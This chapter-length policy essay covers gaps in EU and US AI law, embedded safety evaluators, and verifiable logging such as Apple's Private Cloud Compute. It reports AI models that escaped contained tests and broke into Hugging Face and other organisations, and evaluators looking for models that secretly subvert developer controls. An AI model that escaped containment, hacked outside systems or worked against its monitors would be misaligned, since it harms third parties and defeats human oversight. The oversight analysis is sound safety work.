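The Act also exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 version gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A police force that buys face-recognition software just before the starting date could have much longer to comply than one that buys a new product just after.

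### Military, defence and national security

Article 2(3) exempts AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police to find a burglar, the Act applies to that use. A product for both military and civilian customers must also meet the Act's requirements.

The legislators explained these exemptions in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and security services have particular operational needs. For defence, they considered public international law more appropriate because it already governs the use of lethal force.

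The treaties are a good reason for the Commission not to supervise spy agencies, but they don't settle how wide the exemption should be. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or hand it to security services. It held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Digital-rights groups, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, object that the Act's exemption is so broad that governments could use it to avoid the Act's safeguards. The Act doesn't define national security, so a government that uses face-recognition cameras at a protest has some freedom to classify that use as national security.

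International law is also a poor substitute for the Act on logging. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians but don't require an army to keep an automatic record of what an AI system recommended. Rules written specifically for military AI are still not binding, according to *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) by CFG, a European think tank. Only 35 of the 85 states at a February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed its final document on military AI, and the United States and China did not. About 60 had backed a similar text in 2024. CFG thought the outlook for national security was worse, because the Act already exempts it.

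Depending on the country, national bodies such as parliamentary committees, courts and inspectors of the intelligence services can still investigate. But they can read a log only if national law or the service's own rules required someone to keep one.

### The closed part of the register

The Act creates an EU database in which providers register most of the listed high-risk systems. Public authorities must also register their own use, but private deployers don't have to. A reader might find a face-recognition product there without learning which shops or banks use it.

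Under Article 49(4), systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can open. Their entries omit the description of the system's data and how it works, and the summary of the authority's assessment of the effects on people's rights. The supervisor still receives the assessment itself.

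Elsewhere, the Act protects investigations by shielding "sensitive operational data", meaning information whose release could endanger criminal proceedings. A log of searches can easily fit that description, but the name of a product and the police force that bought it usually won't. A smuggler gains little from learning that border guards use an AI lie detector, but an asylum seeker's lawyer needs to know because the client may have failed its test. EDRi and other groups campaigned for a public record of such uses, including those in policing and migration, and they are right about most entries. The Act could have reserved the closed section for the few that would reveal an investigative method.

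The police still have logging duties, and their supervisor must be a data-protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. If a police force develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Inspectors can demand immediate access, but only those with the right security clearance may read it.

### One face-recognition product, three customers

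Imagine that in 2028 a company starts selling a program that compares faces in recorded footage with a database of photographs. A bank uses it to look for known fraudsters in its branches, a police force to find robbery suspects, and a military intelligence service to look for foreign agents.

If the bank used face recognition only to confirm that a customer opening its app was who they claimed to be, the system would not be high-risk and the Act would require no log. Searching footage of everyone in a branch is high-risk, and it may be unlawful anyway under the GDPR, which restricts the use of biometric data.

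| | Bank | Police force | Military intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Article 12's minimum | Article 12's minimum, plus logs under police data-protection law | The Act requires none |
| Minimum retention | Six months, unless other law differs | Six months, unless other law differs | Depends on national rules |
| Register | Public entry for the product, none for the bank | Entry in the closed section | None |
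| Supervisor | Market regulator or financial supervisor, and the data-protection authority | Data-protection authority or equally independent body | None under the Act, only national overseers |
| Outside approval of searches for a suspect | Not under the Act | A court or similar authority, except when first identifying a suspect | Depends on national law |

The law requires more records from the police than from the bank. A separate EU directive on police data requires logs that show when and why personal data was consulted each time and, as far as possible, who consulted it. An officer who searched for an ex-partner should therefore appear in those logs. The AI Act also requires the force to note each use of the system in the police file and to report on that use to the supervisors every year.

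Two people must separately confirm a match before the bank acts on it. National lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police if they consider it disproportionate, in which case an officer could act on a match that only one person had checked.

The intelligence service gets the same program, which must have a logging function because the company also sells it to civilian customers. But the exemption applies "with or without modification", so the Act doesn't stop the service from switching the function off. The service could not argue that a logging function is too difficult to build, because the company would already have built one.

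### Research and testing before release

Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university team studying how well software reads emotions from faces could build a program with no logging. If the university then used the program to watch students during exams, the exemption would no longer apply. Until then, the university's ethics committee could examine the project, and so could the data-protection authority if it involved personal data.

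Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before an AI system or model reaches the market or goes into service. This is useful to AI companies because every product goes through that stage. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tries out a recruitment program on real job applicants generally needs their informed consent and a national authority's approval of its testing plan.

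The recitals justify both exemptions on the grounds of scientific freedom and support for innovation. A model that stays in the laboratory should pose little risk to outsiders, but several models got out in 2026.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

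On 31 July the Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later its AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. On 24 August the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked about security, outside testing and how providers monitor their models after release.

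In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the hacks. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's panel of independent experts contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

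The companies can answer the Commission only from their own records. Anthropic learned of its incidents by searching old transcripts. Article 12 did not require it to keep them, because the article covers high-risk systems and general-purpose models are not in themselves high-risk. Developers of the most powerful models must instead assess risks, and document and report serious incidents. A company that had saved no transcripts could truthfully tell the Commission that it knew of no other escapes.

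Even a known incident may go unreported. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required on an incident in May. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

### Whether an escaped agent is still in testing

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product goes on the market or into service. He saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

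A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In September it had told Soares, more broadly, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. On that view, a company could break the law by failing to assess the risk of an escape, even if none occurred.

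The last sentence of Article 2(8) keeps real-world testing within the Act, but it may not help the Commission here. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how the sentence applies to a model that gets out of a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run to gather data outside a laboratory. This definition fits an accidental escape badly, because OpenAI did not set out to run a trial on Hugging Face.

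Scannell is probably right that the exemption covers the test itself. Extending it to the intrusion that followed is much harder to justify, because the legislators wanted to protect research and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any.

Other lawyers read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may cover models that a company never releases. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future might not be reportable. If so, whether a regulator learns of an escape could depend on details that have little to do with the harm.

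Article 2(8) still requires testing to comply with the rest of EU law, and national laws against hacking have no exemption for AI developers. But police and data-protection authorities often depend on victims to notice and report intrusions.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, for which the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

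The procedure for such a case has been in force since 10 August. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and require access to a model, and the company can respond to preliminary findings. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model on the EU market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies could say they had already shut that model down and were using another. He suggested that regulators specify in advance what they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems.

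## Laws and outside evaluators that reach AI used only inside a company

The European Commission could question OpenAI about its escaped models because they had broken into another company. Regulators get no such signal from a model that stays inside the company that built it, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, even if thousands of employees and agents rely on it.

Most AI rules, like the EU's AI Act, follow the pattern of product safety law, whose main duties begin when a product goes on sale. AI used inside a company doesn't fit this pattern because it can be put to work without being sold. For example, a company might finish a model in January and let its researchers use it to write code, start training runs and design the next model. By June the model could be doing much of the company's research, but a duty to publish test results before release still wouldn't apply because the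 company hasn't released the model.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also connect a model to private code, change its standing instructions or let it direct other models. Mistakes can reach the public later, because the internal model may help build the next model the company sells.

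### Four sets of rules with the same gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with three American measures: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. All four had gaps in scope, in the timing of checks and in what regulators can find out.

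The federal bill has the clearest scope problem. It would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban those that refuse from deploying their systems. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not affect a developer that refused the request and used its model only internally.

Kwon and Casper think the EU's Act covers most internal use. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", and they consider the exemption for scientific research too narrow to include commercial model development. The Act also treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. Yet they conclude that regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process for internal models, because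 the code requires a detailed report only when a model goes on the market. These two readings are hard to reconcile, because if internal use can put a model on the market, the detailed report should be due too. Until a court decides, companies have an incentive to prefer the reading that requires less reporting.

Checks at fixed times can miss gradual changes. In one of the paper's examples, a company assesses a model in January and then adjusts it every day in February. By March the model can do much more, but the company has reported nothing because it considered each change too small. The company may also have made several copies and trained each for a different job. Both the EU code and the state laws largely let the developer decide which changes matter.

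Regulators also can't request records of a model they don't know about. They can learn about a public model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and rivals' studies, but they depend on the company, an employee or an accident to learn about an internal one. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator can't demand information until it shows that the law applies, but needs that information to show it. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work inside the plants.

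### Why the gaps are hard to close

A researcher who uses a new model to write training code is doing the company's work and testing the model at the same time. If this legally counts as research, a company can describe almost any internal use that way, but if it counts as deployment, a small experiment could require the same paperwork as a product launch.

Secrecy and competition add to the difficulty. An agency can leak the details it collects about training methods, on which companies have spent heavily. A company that protects its best internal model with isolated machines and staff vetting will work more slowly than a rival that doesn't.

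Kwon and Casper weigh several remedies without choosing one. The law could cover models based on what they do, such as whether the company relies on them for important work or whether they can reach sensitive systems. This would target the right models, but the regulator would have to trust the company's description of their use. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would cover a harmless model that sorts millions of emails and miss a dangerous one that a few people use sparingly.

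Other options include new assessments whenever a model gains a dangerous ability, and personal liability for executives who lie about internal systems. Companies could also keep continuous records of changes, test results and incidents for regulators to inspect, which would make the other remedies more practical. In the January example, an inspector could use the records to check whether February's changes were as small as the company believed. The agency would have to pay for staff who can understand the records, but banking and nuclear regulators already employ specialists for similar work.

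### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Their rules on internal use are nearly identical and apply to large developers of the most advanced models.

Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that having 200 engineers use a model all day isn't extensive use because most of its staff have no access.

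| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives summaries of internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services, every three months | An office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
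| Registration of developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Whistleblower rules in the law itself | Yes, for some employees | None |

The public sees the framework and the reports on released models. The summaries of internal-use risks are confidential, although officials can share them with certain other parts of government. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

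These are the most explicit rules on internal AI in the study, and they give officials information they would otherwise have to guess at. But officials receive only a summary, without the test results or logs behind it, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that lets officials check the summary. Officials will learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which internal models those companies have.

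### Protection for employees who speak up

Kwon and Casper argue that employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations inside a company. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give monthly updates on its investigation.

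The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a colleague's agents leave no log, as one Anthropic employee's agents did, may not qualify. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which may not help because it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and running a powerful agent without a log may be legal even if it is dangerous.

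RAISE adds no whistleblower protection, but New York's labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee may find it hard to show that a poorly tested model poses such a danger if the model has never been released outside the company.

### Apollo's proposed oversight board

In April 2025, before California passed its law, Apollo Research's report *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed a system for governing internal use of AI. Apollo was concerned that a misaligned model working on AI research could sabotage its successors, and that a few people with a powerful private model could gain power unnoticed.

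Under Apollo's proposal, a company would write rules on who may use a model internally and for what purpose. A technical team would apply the rules, and an internal oversight board would supervise the team. The company would also disclose important facts about its internal models to selected government bodies, but not to the public. Government and company would plan together for emergencies.

The oversight board could stop a research team from approving its own use of a risky model, but like other internal checks, it would do less to restrain the chief executive. Disclosure to government is the stronger part of the proposal because a company can't fire a government official for asking difficult questions. SB 53 requires a modest form of this disclosure through confidential summaries, but it does not require an oversight board.

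### Evaluators with a desk at the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access is essential. Outsiders used to test mainly a model's final version, shortly before release. According to Apollo, such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model.

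In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that this access had begun with a team from METR. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

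The six-person METR team has Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that the team can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

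### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice but concluded that the access fell short of Altman's pledge.

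At least one of the assessors, the non-profit research lab Transluce, agrees with him about the access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce will study OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

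According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team will look for subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developers' controls. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs in internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see records from OpenAI's misalignment monitoring.

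Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than outside assessment. He has a point, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
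| Scope | Risk assessment, using most of the tools that Anthropic's own risk team has | Subversion in training, testing and internal use | Selected tests of released and unreleased models |
| Publication | No company veto over conclusions | Two public reports | A public report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |

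These terms are much better than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contract excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

Transluce can still publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, not those used only inside the company, which are the models outsiders know least about. If it finds that an internal model deceives its users, it can tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings.

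Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from office rumours. But suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, and no log covers those two days. Apollo couldn't prove the gap from records, so OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

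OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In computer security, a delay gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, and the same reasoning applies to a flaw in a monitor. There is much less reason to delay a finding that OpenAI trained a model badly, since attackers could do little with it. METR published its November assessment of Anthropic a week after finishing the work, so an assessment of a leading company doesn't need a long delay.

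### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the best test so far of what an evaluator can achieve with deep access. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The work began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so METR may have done some of it under older terms.

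METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the old rate or as high as 3 times. Progress that used to take a year would take about nine months at 1.3 times the old rate and four months at 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but it was very unsure.

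The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

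Scores from unreleased models strengthen the case that AI progress has accelerated, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With scores from only the released models, a sceptic could much more easily argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was defensible as a description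 of the estimate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An official who receives only a summary under SB 53 could, like a reader of the public report, get an accurate statement without being able to see what it leaves out.

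If METR's main estimate is right, progress is now twice as fast, so each of California's quarterly summaries also covers as much progress as six months used to bring.

### What the redactions removed

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

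The redacted material included analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. A bottleneck is anything that could hold back progress even if AI did more of the work, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. A twofold speed-up might soon level off if there is a bottleneck, but otherwise it could keep growing, because each improved model would help build the next. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check that finding, which concerns one of the most important questions in the assessment.

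Expert readers might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside the two organisations can repeat this analysis, because most of its best evidence is redacted.

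Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That review concerned the risk of agents working against their developers, while the November one required data on how Anthropic builds its models, which would be much more useful to competitors.

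Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could accelerate the race it worries about. That reason justifies keeping the evidence from rivals, and therefore from the public, but not from a government official who is legally bound to protect it.

### Evaluators who depend on permission

In September, before METR's assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client company would normally have to stay off that company's audit.

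METR limits one conflict of interest by refusing payment from companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies provide only access and tokens, the units of text for which AI companies usually charge. But access may influence an evaluator more than money would, because METR can't do this kind of work without it. Even honest staff might soften a sentence that could lose METR future access.

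METR's published reviews suggest that this hasn't stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. In November it again disagreed publicly with the company, over the early-warning threshold.

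Gyges' argument about authority is stronger than the one about friendships. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't order the company to produce a document, preserve a log or pause a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors can act on what they find because they have legal powers that the companies they oversee can't withdraw.

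Voluntary evaluation is still useful while the law is weak. METR learned more about Anthropic's unreleased models in eleven weeks than a state official is likely to learn from four quarterly summaries. Its staff also have technical skills that a new government office would take years to acquire.

A legislature could keep these advantages and make evaluators less dependent on developers' permission. It could require each large developer to admit a qualified evaluator, bar the developer from ending an assessment early, and require that a regulator receive the unredacted report. OpenAI already does part of this by letting its board's safety committee see Transluce's complete findings, but the committee is part of the company being assessed. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. A subpoena could recover what readers of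 the November assessment missed, but Congress would need a new one for each assessment, and by then the models would have changed again.

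## Logs that record the operator and that outsiders can check

METR can check Anthropic's records only while Anthropic gives it access. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), an AI service that opened in 2024, each user's phone checks the software on Apple's servers, without needing anyone's permission, before it sends them any data. PCC keeps nothing that users write, but Apple lists the software on its servers in a public log.

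Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in June 2024, starts from the problem that outsiders generally can't verify a cloud company's claim that it doesn't log certain data. Zero data retention has the same problem. The company may also break its promise by accident, for example if a new version of its software starts saving prompts or an engineer looking for a fault records thousands of requests.

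### One request, from phone to server

Suppose a woman asks her iPhone to summarise forty emails about her father's illness, and the task is too big for the model on the phone. The phone prepares a request for PCC and leaves out anything that identifies her. It attaches a single-use token that shows the request is valid but not who sent it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address.

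A load balancer, which distributes work among servers, then offers the phone a small group of them. It can't identify the phone's user, so it can't steer her emails to a tampered server.

Each server has to provide an attestation, a signed statement from its security hardware that contains fingerprints of the code the server is running. The phone sends a request only to servers whose fingerprints match a release listed in Apple's public log, and it encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.

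The server has to decrypt the emails because, as Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) explains, methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. It writes the summary, sends it back and deletes the data. Apple left out general-purpose logging and the remote shell, which engineers normally use to log in to a distant machine. Only measurements that Apple specified and reviewed beforehand can leave the server. Each restart also creates new encryption keys for the server's storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

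NIST's rules call for logging what privileged users do. Apple has instead tried to remove privileged access to the running servers in its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) system. The people with the most power over PCC are now those who can approve new software, and they can't use that power without leaving an entry in a public log.

Apple promised to publish each release of that software within 90 days of logging it, so phones could trust a release for up to three months before independent researchers can examine it. A harmful release could do a lot of damage in that time, but Apple could not remove its log entry afterwards without being detected.

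*Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools Apple released in October 2024. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac, check the log's consistency and read some of the source code, including the program that filters what servers may log. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

This design also prevents Apple from investigating misuse. If a thief sent PCC the sixty requests from the stolen-key example, Apple would have no transcripts to compare. That is a reasonable tradeoff for summarising family emails, but it would be harder to defend for a model that can break into computer networks.

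### How a log reveals changes

Outsiders need a way to check that the owner of a public log hasn't rewritten it. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it. If *H* is the hash function and *e* stands for an entry, then:

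- *h₁* = *H*(*e₁*)
- *h₂* = *H*(*h₁*, *e₂*)
- *h₃* = *H*(*h₂*, *e₃*)

Suppose *e₂* records that an administrator opened a customer's file, and the administrator rewrites that entry. That changes *h₂*, which changes *h₃* and every later fingerprint. The administrator could recalculate them all, so the chain exposes the edit only if somebody else kept a copy of a later fingerprint.

In 1998 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design for logs on machines that an attacker might take over. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then derives a new key from it and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Friday gets the current key but can't recover the earlier ones needed to forge Thursday's entries.

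Chains are slow to check because a reader has to recalculate every later link to confirm that an early entry belongs to a long log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. A log of 1,048,576 entries starts with one fingerprint per entry, and each round of pairing halves the number. After 20 rounds a single fingerprint remains, called the root.

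To prove that an entry is in the log, the log's owner supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each of the 20 levels. The reader combines these with the entry's own fingerprint and checks that the result equals the root. The 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each, and doubling the log's length adds only one more fingerprint.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach used trees of this kind for audit logs in 2009. In their example of a log with 80 million events, a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that the log included one event, while their prototype needed three kilobytes. Their design also lets an auditor confirm that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged.

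Certificate Transparency brought publicly checkable logs to the web in 2013. Browsers use certificates to tell a real bank's website from a fake. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, had created false ones, including one for Google. Companies that issue certificates now enter them in public logs, and major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. Apple's phones apply a similar rule to server software.

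A dishonest log owner could still show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses make this harder by signing each new root they see, so users can check that they all have the same root. Anthropic says its reviewers can't alter the log of their access to customers' text. It could let customers check this by having witnesses sign that log's root every day.

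### Google and Meta's versions

Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone checks the server's fingerprints against a ledger that a third party holds. This arrangement is stronger than one in which the company under scrutiny holds the ledger.

When Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, users had to trust Google more than they had to trust Apple. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) shows that Google published fingerprints of its server programs, but its servers verified one another against Google's internal list. A server that passed received a secret key from Google, and the phone checked for that key. Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. The design protected users well against a rogue engineer,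 but much less against Google itself, which ran the servers, kept the list and issued the keys.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google had published the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof record of its server software. Devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. Google also plans for the service to stop erasing everything after each task and to store users' context encrypted, with the keys only on their devices.

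Meta made a similar change for its AI glasses that month. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that every production software image goes into a publicly witnessed ledger, and the glasses will not connect if verification fails. Meta stores information for later use, but only the user can supply the key.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that protect the data | Apple's own; on Google Cloud, chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google | AMD's and Google's own | AMD's and NVIDIA's |
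| User content after a request | None | None so far, with encrypted memory planned | Encrypted storage for some features on glasses |
| Software record in 2026 | Public log that phones check | Public record that devices will be able to check | Witnessed ledger that glasses check |

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some PCC requests would run on Google Cloud. Apple still controls the software and keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service. However, it said the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

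The Canadian AI company Cohere now offers encrypted processing that it says neither it nor the cloud provider can see into. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that runs its models so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. A bank could then verify a supplier's promise of zero retention instead of relying on the contract. Attestation could also show which system prompt a chatbot is running, unlike the files xAI copied by hand.

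### Missing entries, faulty software and unsound chips

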